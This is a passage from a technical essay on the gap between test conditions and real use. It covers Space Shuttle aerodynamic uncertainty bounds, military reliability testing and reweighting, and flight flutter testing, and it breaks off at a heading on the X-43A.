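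Weil and Powers also used probability to decide how much error the control system had to handle. They assumed that a single error had up to a 1 in 100 chance of being as large as its limit, so two independent errors would both be that large about once in 10,000 cases. They wanted the system to handle anything more likely than that. By their reckoning, it had to handle one error at 1.6 times its limit, two errors at their limits, or a whole group at half their limits.

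In simulated entries, a single error had to reach two to three times its limit before control became significantly worse, and the worst pairs had to reach about twice their limits. Weil and Powers estimated the chance of losing control through a group of errors at about 1 in 10 trillion. The margin of about two is useful, but that probability is hard to take seriously because it comes from the extreme tail of a bell curve, and data from about a dozen aircraft cannot show whether errors that large follow that curve.

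### Testing the control system against the bounds

NASA's pilots tried 26 sets of variations in almost 600 simulator runs, most of them completed by December 1977. The runs exposed several serious problems, including one with roll control. At high speed, moving the ailerons also swung the nose sideways, and the resulting sideslip rolled the Orbiter in the opposite direction more strongly than the ailerons did. The original control system relied on this reversed response. With some unfavourable errors, however, the response returned to normal near Mach 5 while the system was still using the reversed one.

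The engineers changed the control system so that thrusters at the rear, called yaw jets, started each turn and the ailerons only coordinated it. They delayed use of the rudder until the Orbiter had slowed to Mach 3.5, the highest speed at which they could count on it even if the errors were unfavourable. For the early flights, they planned to keep the angle of attack above 15 degrees until then. They also adjusted the normal position of the elevons, because it affected how well the ailerons worked.

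With another set of errors applied, firing a single yaw jet could turn the Orbiter the wrong way, so the engineers changed the system to fire at least two. They also limited the pressure of the oncoming air to protect the vehicle near Mach 2, where it might be barely stable. The bounds also affected how NASA loaded the Orbiter. The design allowed a centre of gravity between 65% and 67.5% of the way along the body, but with the pitching-moment variations applied, the elevons could not stay in their planned positions over that whole range. NASA chose 66.7% for the first flight and wrote a narrow range around it into the flight rules.

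The engineers kept 7 of the 26 sets for most of the formal verification. One of the 7 combined the strongest controls with the greatest stability. It helped balance the others, because a designer who considered only weak controls could have made the system's responses too strong.

Gamble and colleagues describe the order of decisions in the formal verification:

1. Engineers first ran the complete guidance and control system with the nominal aerodynamics, meaning the predicted values.
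2. They ran it again with the variations. If it coped, verification of that case was complete.
3. If it failed, they repeated the case with the smaller tolerances. If it failed again, they had to change the design and restart the process.
4. If it passed with tolerances but had failed with variations, aerodynamicists reviewed whether that combination of errors was credible. A management board then decided whether to accept the risk or require a redesign.

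The engineers expected errors at least as large as the tolerances, so the system had to handle them. They could debate whether a failure with variations mattered, because that combination of errors might never occur.

The team stopped the first formal verification, in September 1979, after 35 runs and identified 41 software anomalies, 21 of them related to flight control. Most had been much smaller or absent in earlier simulations that did not include the whole guidance system. Loose heat-shield tiles had delayed the launch, which gave the engineers time to review the design. When they repeated the verification in August and September 1980, they found 16 anomalies, mostly minor.

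One significant problem remained near Mach 5, when low stability coincided with very strong winds. The managers accepted it for the first flight after analysis showed that April winds caused less severe problems than the worst-case winds in the simulation. If thrusters failed in this speed range, the crew was to switch the Orbiter from one bank to the other by hand, and more slowly. These bank reversals helped control where the Orbiter came down.

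In January 1980, researchers at NASA's Langley centre found in a tunnel test at Mach 6 that directional stability was very different from the official prediction. None of the error bounds allowed for this difference. The prediction assumed that the effect of sideslip increased in a straight line, but in some cases this held only for the first half degree. Earlier tests had used steps of 1 degree or more, and most had used 2. Simulations showed that the real curve, combined with winds and other errors, could cause a loss of control during a bank reversal. NASA changed the first flight's path to avoid a reversal near Mach 6.

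The variations changed the slope of the line but did not allow for a curve. Langley's researchers found the problem in a test for unrelated research, just over a year before the planned launch. Without that test, the Orbiter might have made its first reversal in this region with a control system that engineers had tested only against a straight-line response.

### The first entry

The Orbiter landed safely, but high in the atmosphere its nose had tended to rise more than predicted. The pitching-moment coefficient differed from the prediction by about 0.03, five times the spread of 0.006 in the repeated tunnel tests described above, which were run at lower speeds. To balance the vehicle, the body flap had to move about twice as far as the engineers had expected. According to Young and colleagues, the error above Mach 10 was well outside the variations, even though these included the allowance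 for hot air.

At about Mach 24 the flap was 16 degrees down. The engineers had treated 16.3 degrees as its furthest downward position in their trim calculations before the flight, although it could physically move to 22.5. The choice of centre of gravity probably helped, since an Orbiter balanced further back would have needed even more flap. The error bound was too small, but because of it the designers had already avoided the rear end of the permitted range for the centre of gravity.

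Explaining the error took years. Engineers considered the high Mach number, friction in the thick boundary layer and the chemistry of hot air as possible causes, and some suspected that the flap was less effective than predicted. Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster (1995), in *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly*, distinguished between these explanations by testing models in five tunnels and calculating the airflow at both tunnel and flight conditions.

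The main cause was a change in the air's ratio of specific heats, which affects how its pressure changes as it expands. The ratio is 1.4 in ordinary air, but it fell to about 1.14 near the Orbiter's body because much of the energy behind the shock wave went into vibrating and splitting molecules. The underside curved away from the flow over roughly the last fifth of the Orbiter, so the air expanded there, and the lower ratio made its pressure drop further than in a wind tunnel. The air therefore pushed up less on the broad rear of the vehicle, and the nose rose.

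The researchers imitated this without heating air to reentry temperatures by filling a tunnel with carbon tetrafluoride, a heavy gas whose ratio of specific heats is about 1.15 in the layer behind the shock. Changing from air to this gas at the same Mach and Reynolds numbers moved the pitching moment by 0.029 with the body flap level and by 0.027 with it 16.3 degrees down, both close to the error in flight. A helium tunnel came much closer to the Mach and Reynolds numbers of flight, but its results were wrong in the opposite direction, with the nose tending to fall, because helium's ratio is 1.67.

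Computation supported the same explanation. With the flap about 16 degrees down, Brauckmann and colleagues calculated a change of 0.028 between tunnel and flight. With the flap level, the calculated change was 0.040, because the flap was more effective in the calculations for flight than in those for the tunnel. According to an analysis of the first flights, however, the original prediction of the flap's effectiveness was correct, and the researchers did not resolve this disagreement. In an earlier paper, *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (1994), the Orbiter's calculated aerodynamic values were within 5% of those measured in flight, and the calculated flap angle needed for balance was within 10%.

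In Europe, Muylaert, Walpot and colleagues then tested the explanation in *Extrapolation from Wind Tunnel to Flight* by comparing an ordinary Mach 10 tunnel with a French one that produces very hot air for a short time. The change in pitching moment between the two supported the hot-air explanation. In flight, the effect began near Mach 10 and levelled off near Mach 16. They calculated that the behaviour of hot air accounted for 0.033 of the change and the higher Mach number for only 0.0045.

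They also estimated the remaining uncertainty in the hot-air effect at 17%, equivalent to 1.9 degrees of body flap. Their prediction differed from the flight result by the equivalent of 1.3 degrees, so this time the bound was wide enough. But they already knew the flight result, which made this a much easier test than the one the Shuttle's engineers faced.

Those engineers had foreseen the cause and direction of the error, but not its size. They had put their only estimate of the error into the bounds. When engineers have good reason to expect an error in one direction, it is better to shift the prediction that way and then set bounds around the new value. Even a rough correction would have left less error for the bounds to cover.

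### Results from the first four flights

Young and colleagues compared measurements from the first four flights with the variations. The Orbiter's stability and control coefficients were generally closer to their predicted values than those of most earlier aircraft.

| Quantity | Flight compared with prediction | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Pitching moment above Mach 10 | Nose-up error of about 0.03 on the first flight | Well outside |
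| Pitching balance from Mach 3 to Mach 10 | Reasonably close | Inside |
| Lift divided by drag | Close at high speed; 5 to 10% better than predicted below Mach 1 | Inside down to about Mach 1 |
| Rudder effectiveness | Close | Inside |
| Sideways stability and aileron effectiveness | Mostly close, with larger errors at a few speeds | Near the limits in places |

Gamble and colleagues concluded that the variations were not too cautious, because most coefficients differed from prediction by about as much as the variations allowed at some point during entry. If the designers had used only the tolerances, they would have prepared the control system for smaller errors than it encountered.

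During the first bank manoeuvre, the Orbiter also swung up to 4 degrees from side to side, far more than in the simulations. Exhaust from the yaw jets disturbed the air flowing over the vehicle, and the engineers had predicted the resulting roll badly. They had tried to reproduce this interaction in wind tunnels by matching ratios between the jets and the surrounding flow, but Young and colleagues report that the right ratio was still unknown after the flights. The oscillation died away, and the jets were more effective overall than predicted.

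NASA planned no test manoeuvres for the first entry, to keep it as gentle as possible. From the second flight, the crew and the onboard computer carried out short manoeuvres to measure individual coefficients. The computer's manoeuvres gave better data because it could move one control by an exact amount at an exact time. The normal control system made it difficult to isolate the effect of each control, because it responded to any disturbance by using every control available. Engineers could not safely switch it off, so they added the test commands to its own.

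There was little time for these tests because the Orbiter descended from 400,000 feet to the runway in about 30 minutes and passed through each speed only once. The second flight included 25 manoeuvres. NASA then reduced the number to ease the crew's workload, and the planned programme grew from 10 flights to 17. Before each flight, engineers simulated the manoeuvres with the worst-case errors, and later with the coefficients they had already measured.

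The tests soon narrowed some of the bounds. After four flights, the results for the yaw jets were consistent enough for engineers to raise the jets' predicted effectiveness and reduce its uncertainty. This let NASA safely allow a centre of gravity further forward, which it needed for payloads on the seventh and ninth flights. Above Mach 10, the ailerons worked better than predicted when the elevons pointed down, which suggested that they might work worse when the elevons pointed up. The engineers had too little data to tell, so they scheduled more tests with the elevons up and would not relax the remaining limits until those were done.

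### Errors during ascent

The launch also differed from prediction. Wallace, Austin and colleagues report in *The Space Shuttle Launch Vehicle Aerodynamic Verification Challenges* that the Shuttle climbed more steeply than planned on its first flight and was about 10,000 feet too high when it dropped its solid rocket boosters. The aerodynamic forces calculated from the flight data differed from the predictions by more than the variations. At first the engineers thought the calculated forces must be wrong, because they considered the variations conservative. They accepted the results after reconstructing the flight path and seeing similar forces on the next two flights.

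Pressure at the back of the Shuttle was higher than predicted, which also affected the flow further forward. Part of the error arose because the wind tunnel tests simulated the rocket exhaust without properly accounting for its temperature. Wallace and colleagues assumed that the rest came from the difference in Reynolds number between model and vehicle, but the tests needed to settle this were not finished.

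Hot gas that the wind tunnels did not reproduce thus contributed to the largest errors in both ascent and entry. The variations worked much better for the rudder and ailerons, where engineers had relevant experience from earlier aircraft. Engineers could use past errors to set a reasonable allowance for similar ones. They needed a separate estimate for physics that earlier aircraft had not encountered, and their estimate for the pitching moment at high speed was too small.

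When NASA replaced the tolerances with the larger variations in its ascent planning, it had to change the Shuttle's angle of attack to protect the structure, which reduced the payload by about 800 pounds. Measurements from the early flights showed that the wings needed still more protection, so NASA changed the angle again and lost about another 1,100 pounds. Before the first launch, the engineers had not developed a way to calculate the air loads on the wing from flight data, and the Shuttle had too few pressure sensors to make up for this. They had to rely on strain gauges, several of which turned out to have the wrong scale or reversed polarity.

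## Correcting test results for the way a system will be used

The Shuttle's engineers took their widest error bounds from the record of earlier aircraft. The US armed forces have a similar record for weapons and vehicles, because most of these go through two kinds of test. Engineers run developmental tests during design to find and fix faults. Operational tests come later, with typical users and realistic conditions. When both tests measure the same quantity, the difference between the results gives an idea of how much the developmental test left out.

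### The gap between the two kinds of test

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) reproduces an unpublished comparison of 44 Army systems from 1995 to 2004, all from the most expensive class of programme. Each system had results from both kinds of test, fairly close together in time, and both results used the same version of the mean time between failures. A vehicle that fails 10 times in 1,000 hours has a mean time between failures of 100 hours.

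The comparison divides the developmental figure by the operational one. A system that ran for 200 hours between failures when engineers tested it and 100 hours when soldiers did has a ratio of 2. The chart shows the logarithm of this ratio, which is zero when the two tests agree. On this scale, a ratio of 2 is as far above zero as a ratio of 1/2 is below it. The council concluded that reliability tends to be considerably lower in operational tests than in late developmental tests.

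The ratio for any one system is weak evidence, because if each test recorded five failures, chance alone would typically make the two figures differ by a factor of up to about 1.9. But chance produces ratios below 1 about as often as above it, so it cannot explain a general tendency in one direction.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Programmes often go on to operational testing because their developmental results look good. Some of those results were lucky, so measured reliability would tend to fall even if the conditions stayed the same. But engineers usually repair some faults between the two tests, which should raise the later figure.

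The council gives four likely causes:

- Highly trained people operate the system in developmental tests. An earlier panel called them ["golden crews"](National Research Council).

- The tests leave out enemy forces and their countermeasures.
- The events follow a script, so the operators often know what is coming.
- Models or simulations stand in for some of the system's functions.

Testing with expert operators and scripted events causes usage error, because real users are less skilled and their tasks are less predictable. Leaving out opponents or simulating functions causes condition error. Simulated functions may also explain why faults in the connections between systems often first appear in operational tests.

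Many systems miss their targets in realistic tests. Of 52 evaluations that the Pentagon's test office sent to Congress for 2006 to 2011, half found that the system had missed its reliability threshold, and 30% found it unsuitable for use in the field. The National Research Council reports that the Pentagon cancelled none of these systems. In *Test and Evaluation for Reliability*, Freeman and Dickinson cite a 2015 assessment in which only about half of systems met their reliability requirements, a share they describe as steady over time. These figures do not measure how much performance drops between developmental and realistic tests, since a system may already have missed its target in developmental testing.

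A programme manager who expects reliability to drop between developmental and operational testing can set a higher target for the developmental tests. If reliability usually halves and the requirement is 100 hours between failures, the system should reach 200 hours in developmental testing. Paul Ellner, an Army reliability analyst who spoke at the council's workshop, recommended such a margin but warned against relying on it. Some failures in operational tests are ones the engineers have already seen, now happening more often, but others are new. Making a system more reliable under developmental test conditions may do nothing to prevent failures that those conditions never trigger.

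### Reweighting by use

Sometimes the test includes every important kind of use, but in the wrong proportions. Ellner's example was a vehicle that covers rough terrain in 10% of its test runs but will do so in 80% of its missions. Suppose it fails 5 times per 1,000 km on rough ground and once per 1,000 km on smooth ground, and that these percentages are shares of the distance driven. Multiplying each failure rate by its share gives the overall rate:

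Test: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 failures per 1,000 km

Use: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 failures per 1,000 km

The vehicle will fail three times as often in use as in the test, although it performs no worse on either kind of ground.

Reweighting removes this usage error but increases the sampling error. In a 10,000 km test, the vehicle would cover only 1,000 km of rough ground and fail there about five times. After reweighting, those five failures determine most of the estimate, and its standard error rises from about 0.4 to 1.8 failures per 1,000 km. If the testers had instead driven 8,000 km on rough ground, the standard error would be about 0.6. Planning the test with the right proportions is therefore better than reweighting the results afterwards. Ellner called this "balanced" testing, in which stress on the system builds up at the same rate as in a real mission.

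The weights can also be wrong. They usually come from a mission profile, an official description of the missions and environments that planners expect. If rough ground turns out to make up 60% of the distance instead of 80%, the rate is 3.4 failures per 1,000 km. Reporting the two terrain rates separately lets each user apply their own proportions. The National Research Council criticises the common practice of reporting only a combined figure, because that figure can hide a condition in which the system does badly. If engineers can't fix such a weakness, commanders who know about it can avoid using the system in that condition.

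### The turret that failed when the vehicle moved

In another of Ellner's examples, reweighting closed only part of the gap between developmental and operational test results. In the developmental test of a vehicle with a turret, the contractor's technicians operated the vehicle while it stood still and drew electricity from the base. The turret accounted for 8% of the failure rate, and its share rose to 23.9% when analysts reweighted the results to match the mission profile. In the operational test, soldiers drove the vehicle on its own power, and the turret's share was 60.4%.

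The reweighted results still underestimated the turret's share of failures. They implied about 0.31 turret failures for every failure elsewhere in the vehicle, but the operational test produced about 1.5, nearly five times as many. Even if the rest of the vehicle had failed exactly as often as the reweighted results implied, the whole vehicle would have failed 1.9 times as often as they predicted.

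Reweighting could give more importance to what the technicians had done with the turret, but it could not correct for the effects of driving, because the test included none. The comparison also could not show whether movement, the power supply or the change of crew contributed most to the worse results, because all three changed at once. To separate their effects, engineers would have to change one at a time, for instance by having the technicians operate the turret on a moving vehicle. Ellner chose this case because it was striking, so it is weak evidence of the usual size of the error.

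### Learning from the gaps of earlier systems

If testers cannot reproduce the missing conditions, they can look at how much reliability fell in earlier systems. Ellner recommended a Bayesian method for this, citing work from 2000 by Steffey and colleagues. The analyst starts with a prior, which here assigns a probability to each possible size of the gap between developmental and operational results, and revises it as new data arrive.

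Suppose that reliability halved in a typical earlier vehicle and fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3 in about two-thirds of earlier vehicles. A new vehicle runs for 100 hours between failures in a long developmental test. Before any operational testing, the best forecast is 50 hours, with about a two-thirds chance that the true figure is between 34 and 75.

The vehicle then fails 8 times in 200 hours of operational testing, or once every 25 hours. Eight failures are too few to give a precise estimate on their own, so the analyst combines the forecast with the new result, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. The combined estimate is about 34 hours between failures, with a two-thirds range of 26 to 44. An analyst who had assumed no typical gap, but the same spread, would have estimated 46 hours, so the choice of prior still matters after the operational test.

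Such methods are attractive because operational tests are often short. In an example from Freeman and Dickinson, a system required to average 100 hours between failures fails 5 times in 723 hours. The estimated average is 145 hours, but the 80% confidence interval runs from 78 to 297, so the test has not shown that the system meets the requirement. A study of the Army's Stryker armoured vehicles by IDA, the research institute where Freeman and Dickinson worked, quotes an earlier panel's finding that operational testing alone often yields too little data for firm conclusions.

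The National Research Council supported research into these corrections but thought the existing method, developed by Steffey and colleagues, was of limited use unless extended, because it updates only one parameter. For example, a single correction for the whole vehicle might forecast the total number of failures fairly well without showing engineers that most of them would come from the turret.

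The data are also hard to compare. Two tests may differ in their users, environments, software versions and what the scorers count as a failure. Engineers also change the system as they repair it, so part of the gap between an earlier system's two test results may reflect a different design. The council thought the only way to know whether a model accounts for these differences was to compare its estimates with reliability in the field. It recommended building a database of developmental and operational results, and it wanted analysts to document where each prior came from and how much the estimate depends on it.

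Later work has tried to make the uncertainty explicit. A model by Wayne uses the developmental result as the prior for the operational one, but treats the effect of changing environments as another uncertain quantity instead of assuming that the two environments are equivalent. This represents the uncertainty better than pooling the data does, though the analyst still has to decide how large the effect might be.

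### What operational tests miss

Operational tests also give an imperfect measure of reliability in service. They are too short to reveal much about metal fatigue, ageing or slow damage from the environment. They use a few early examples of the system, which may be better or worse than later ones. Testers also simulate the effects of offensive weapons and leave out some activities for safety. A system that passes in every scenario they choose may still fail in one they did not test.

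Testing more vehicles adds hours of data but doesn't show how a vehicle ages beyond the length of its own run. Ten vehicles that run for 10 hours each provide 100 hours of data, but none on the eleventh hour of use. Engineers can get some warning of later failures by measuring wear before anything breaks, for example on tyres or gun barrels. They can also speed up ageing with heavier use, heat or vibration, but they then need a model to convert the results to normal use, and the added stress must not cause failures that would never occur in service.

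Recent reports from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) suggest that realistic testing still uncovers many problems. The table combines DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for the 2024 fiscal year, sent to Congress in January 2025, and its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). A system is "effective" if it can accomplish its mission, and "suitable" if it is reliable, safe and maintainable enough to use in the field.

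| Judgement | Fiscal years 2016–2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System effective | 82 of 154 (53%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| System suitable | 70 of 147 (48%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Testing adequate | 167 of 252 (66%) | 18 of 28 (64%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The sharp fall in suitability in 2025 is based on only 13 systems. If each system still had the 48% chance of being found suitable that applied over the previous nine years, 3 or fewer out of 13 would be found suitable about 6% of the time. The mix of systems also changes from year to year. The long-run figure of about half is therefore more informative than the 2025 result.

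In one recent case, a new radar-jamming pod for Navy aircraft performed at least as well as its predecessor against the threats in the test, FlightGlobal reports. But DOT&E judged it unsuitable for missions, mainly because of its poor reliability.

The table's last row shows that DOT&E found the testing only partly adequate or inadequate in more than a third of the 2025 evaluations. Some test systems differed from the version that went into service, some simulations had not been validated, and some test ranges could not support realistic operations. In such cases the operational test does not fully reproduce the conditions of service either, so the gap between developmental and operational results understates the gap between developmental results and performance in service.

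Analysts may also get fewer new comparisons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut in DOT&E's authorised civilian staff from 126 to 30, arguing that this would save $300 million a year and improve the forces' readiness and efficiency. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required operational tests. Any programme that avoided those tests would add no data to the record analysts use to estimate the gap.

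### Whether similarity can be measured

All these corrections depend on knowing which differences between test and use matter. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Trevor Pinch argued that people judge how similar a test is to actual use and do not simply measure it.

MacKenzie studied the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The United States tested its long-range missiles over the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic. Critics suspected that missiles on the wartime path might consistently land to one side of their targets. An article in The New York Review of Books called this the problem of "bias", the distance between the centre of a group of impacts and the target. More flights over the Pacific could not have revealed a bias that arose only over the Arctic.

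Both sides could therefore accept every measurement and still disagree about accuracy in war. Spinardi (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing*, applies MacKenzie's point to interceptors, the missiles meant to destroy incoming warheads. Confidence in interceptors depends on whether people judge the flight tests similar enough to a real attack. In most tests, the defenders knew what kind of target was coming, when it would arrive and from where, and any decoys were fairly easy to distinguish from the warhead.

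Pinch generalized the argument in a 1993 essay. Testers project a result from the test onto actual use, which is justified only if the two are alike in the respects that matter. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, explains why nobody can fully verify that similarity. An unlimited number of factors might matter, but testers can control only some of them, which they choose using the same beliefs about the system that the test is supposed to examine. Downer has argued elsewhere that predictions for new airliners nevertheless work in practice, partly because of long service experience with similar designs.

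In an interceptor test in December 2002, the part meant to hit the target failed to separate from its booster because vibration had broken a pin in an electronic circuit. The weakness had not shown up in earlier flights because foam softened the vibration. Presumably nobody had regarded the foam as an important difference from real use before this failure.

Judgements of similarity can also serve an organisation's interests. Spinardi argues that after several failures, the agency in charge of missile defence moved to less demanding tests, partly because another public failure would have been politically damaging. The agency had a reasonable technical case for simple tests, since their failures are easier to diagnose, but success in a simple test is weaker evidence that the system would work in an attack.

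This argument applies only partly to the numerical corrections. Once analysts know the failure rates on rough and smooth ground, they can calculate the effect of different proportions of each, and anyone can check the calculation. But choosing to correct for terrain is still a judgement. The analysts who reweighted the turret results made a similar choice, and their calculation could not correct for a difference that their categories left out.

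The Bayesian method can also allow for differences between testing and use that nobody has identified. If reliability fell by half in earlier vehicles, an analyst can expect a similar fall in the next one without knowing the causes. But the analyst must still use judgement to decide which earlier vehicles are similar enough to include, just as the Shuttle's engineers had to choose aircraft for their variations.

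MacKenzie and Pinch are therefore right that every calculation requires a judgement of similarity, but such judgements are not all equally good. The operational test showed that results from the stationary turret poorly predicted those from the moving one, and by how much they differed. An analyst who forecasts the gap for 20 vehicles can compare the forecasts with 20 later results to see whether the comparison group was a sensible choice.

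The argument is strongest where no such check is possible. Nobody has used these interceptors against a nuclear attack, and cost and safety limit realistic tests. *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence* (Spinardi, 2009) reports that a single flight test cost around $100 million at the time. For an Army truck, by contrast, a few months of ordinary driving will reveal most large errors.

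The National Research Council's advice on reporting helps in both cases. The Council advises analysts to separate "demonstrated results", which testers observed directly in an operational test, from "inferred estimates", which depend on a model, and to show how much each inferred estimate changes under different assumptions. For the vehicle on rough ground, a report would then give the two measured failure rates, the forecast of 4.2 failures per 1,000 km, and the assumption that 80% of the vehicle's driving will be on rough ground.

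## Moving to full flight conditions in steps

A forecast such as the one for the vehicle on rough ground may go unchecked until the vehicle enters service. Flight testers can check their forecasts sooner because most aircraft can approach their limits gradually. Testers call this envelope expansion, and an aircraft's flight envelope is the set of combinations of speed, altitude and load at which a pilot may fly it. They use a model to predict how the aircraft will behave in a mild condition, then fly it in that condition and take measurements. They then correct the model and move to a slightly harsher condition only if the corrected model shows that it is safe.

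Each flight is a test under reduced conditions for the next one. Every step still has a condition error, but it comes from a speed increase of a few knots instead of the full difference between a wind tunnel and a dive.

The order of the steps matters too. A fast aircraft faces two hazards at once, the pressure of the oncoming air (dynamic pressure) and the shock waves that form near the speed of sound. Air is thinner at high altitude, so an aircraft can reach a given Mach number there at a lower dynamic pressure. A pilot can therefore test each Mach number at high altitude first and then repeat it lower down, where the forces are greater.

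### Testing for flutter

Flutter is a vibration that can grow until it breaks an aircraft's structure. When a wing bends and twists, the air forces on it change, and above a certain speed these changes add energy to the motion faster than it dissipates. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) traces the first recorded case to a British bomber in 1916 and mentions home-built aircraft that fluttered at only 55 mph.

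Early test pilots flew to maximum speed to see whether flutter occurred. In 1935 a German engineer, von Schlippe, introduced a safer method. He shook the aircraft at its natural frequencies, repeated this at progressively higher speeds, and plotted how strongly the aircraft responded. A steep rise in the response meant that flutter was near. German testers used the method successfully until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed. Kehoe reports that poor shaking and recording equipment probably caused the accident.

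Today the work begins with a ground vibration test, in which engineers support the aircraft softly, shake it, and measure the frequency, shape and damping of each mode. A mode is a pattern in which the aircraft naturally vibrates, and damping is the rate at which the vibration dies away. The engineers use the results to check a computer model of the structure, then add calculated air forces to work out how each mode's damping will change with speed. Where the air forces are hard to calculate, as on a T-shaped tail, they can test a flexible model in a wind tunnel.

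The current US rule for large aircraft, *Aeroelastic stability requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the design to be free of flutter up to 15% above the design dive speed, the highest speed for which engineers design the aircraft. Dynamic pressure rises with the square of speed, so it is about 32% higher at that limit. European rules for small aircraft require a 20% speed margin.

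The rule requires flight flutter tests only up to the dive speed that pilots demonstrate, so engineers rely on calculation for higher speeds, including the extra 15%. The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) describes one accepted method. The calculation must show that the air alone damps every important mode up to the design dive speed. In the extra 15%, it may also include the structure's own damping, which engineers usually take to be 0.03. Damping at that level reduces a vibration's size by about 9% in each cycle.

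In flight, the crew makes the structure vibrate at each speed, and engineers measure the damping, or how the vibration dies away. Garcia (2026), in *Aeroelastic certification with EASA*, a presentation by an expert at the European aviation regulator, calls this test the "last safety net". For small aircraft near their maximum permitted speed, Garcia recommends increasing speed by only 5 to 10 km/h at a time and measuring the damping before each increase.

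A flight test at full speed can still fall short of full conditions if the crew shakes the aircraft too gently. In 1986, testers used control movements and ordinary turbulence to shake a Transavia PL12, and no flutter occurred. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently. In a 1950s test, sharp rudder movements produced no flutter at one speed, but small rockets set it off at a speed 5 knots lower.

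The choice of excitation is still unsettled. Garcia describes a method, new to the European regulator, that the aircraft maker Aura-Aero used to extract damping from the response to turbulence. It captured important modes at fairly high frequencies, but it needs several minutes of data for a precise result. Large aircraft may need another method, partly because an aircraft that has to dive to reach its test speed cannot hold that speed for minutes.

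### Extrapolating the damping

A hypothetical aircraft has a design dive speed of 450 knots, so it must be free of flutter up to about 518 knots. Its testers measure damping of 0.060 at 300 knots, 0.050 at 350 and 0.040 at 400. A straight line through these readings reaches zero at 600 knots, so the aircraft seems to have plenty of margin.

The same line predicts damping of 0.030 at 450 knots. The testers fly there and measure 0.022. The estimate of the flutter speed now depends on how they treat the new reading:

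| Method | Estimated flutter speed |
|---|---|
| Straight line through the first three readings | 600 knots |
| Straight line through all four readings | 548 knots |
| Straight line through the last two readings | 511 knots |
| Curve through the last three readings | 493 knots |

The first two estimates meet the requirement and the last two fail it. The downward bend is a good reason to prefer the lower estimates. If the lowest is right, another step of 50 knots would take the aircraft past its flutter speed.

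Measurement error makes the choice harder. The line through the last two points would reach zero at 554 knots if the last reading were 0.027 instead of 0.022, and at 487 knots if it were 0.017. Repeating the measurement at 450 knots would reduce the sampling error, but would not show whether the damping curve keeps bending downwards at 480 knots.

Smaller speed steps reduce the error that the bend causes in a straight-line forecast of the next damping reading. If damping follows a steady curve, halving the step cuts this error to a quarter. In this example the error at 450 knots was 0.008, and halving the steps to 25 knots would have reduced it to about 0.002. Testers often stop when damping falls to 0.03, though the FAA sets no minimum damping for flight tests. It asks them to look for a clear trend and, if they can't find one, to fly enough test points to be confident that damping is not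 getting worse.

### Flutter that gives little warning

Damping does not always decline so visibly. Kehoe warns that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots, and that engineers cannot reliably extrapolate damping measured at lower speeds.

Flutter usually involves two modes of vibration, often the bending and twisting of a wing. As speed increases, air forces change the frequencies of these modes. If the frequencies come close together, the two motions can combine so that the air adds energy to both. Until then, vibration in each mode may die away almost as quickly as it did at lower speeds.

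A second invented example shows this in its simplest form. A wing has two lightly damped modes, at 5 and 10 cycles per second, when the aircraft is standing still. The last column of the table shows how far apart the modes are, using the squared difference between the squares of their frequencies, as a share of its starting value.

| Speed (knots) | Lower frequency | Higher frequency | Separation |
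|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 100% |
| 300 | 5.7 | 9.6 | 64% |
| 400 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 36% |
| 450 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 19% |
| 500 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 0% |

In this model, both vibrations die away at a constant rate until the frequencies meet, so an engineer who watched only that rate would see no sign of danger at 450 knots. The separation gives a much earlier warning. It falls linearly with the square of the speed, so readings at 300 and 400 knots are enough to predict flutter at about 500 knots.

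Zimmerman and Weissenburger published a more general version in 1964. The motion of two coupled modes leads to an equation of the form

s⁴ + as³ + bs² + cs + d = 0

where the four coefficients depend on the frequencies and damping that testers measure. The flutter margin is

b(c ÷ a) − (c ÷ a)² − d

The flutter margin is positive while both vibrations die away and reaches zero when flutter begins. When the two vibrations are lightly and equally damped, it is almost proportional to the separation in the table. Under simplified assumptions about the air forces, it follows a smooth curve against dynamic pressure, which makes it easier to extrapolate than damping. However, the testers must have picked the two modes that will combine to cause flutter.

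Rick Lind and Marty Brenner of NASA worked on a different approach, the flutterometer, which starts from a computer model of the aircraft. It calculates how close flutter could be in the worst case, given the model's uncertainty, and engineers update the result with flight data at each test point (Lind, 2003, *Flight Testing with the Flutterometer*). The Shuttle's engineers, by contrast, had to set their variations before the first orbital flight.

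NASA compared the methods on the Aerostructures Test Wing, a small wing and boom mounted under an F-15B fighter and flown until the wing fluttered. The engineers could therefore check the predictions against the conditions at which flutter actually occurred, which they can rarely do with a full-size aircraft. In *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, Lind (2003) tested four methods based only on measured data, including damping extrapolation and the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin, and one model-based method.

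*Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter-Prediction Methods* (Lind and Brenner, NASA Tech Briefs, 2003) reports that the traditional methods predicted flutter well only when the wing was already close to it. The flutterometer placed the onset of flutter somewhat too early but gave a reasonable estimate when the wing was much further from it. Small errors in the flutterometer's model could cause large errors in its prediction, so Lind and Brenner recommend relying heavily on the measured data for the final, high-speed points.

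This advice is sensible because a model is most useful when the data come from conditions that are still far from dangerous. But the evidence comes from one small wing, and a full-size aircraft has many more modes that might combine.

### The loss of the first X-43A

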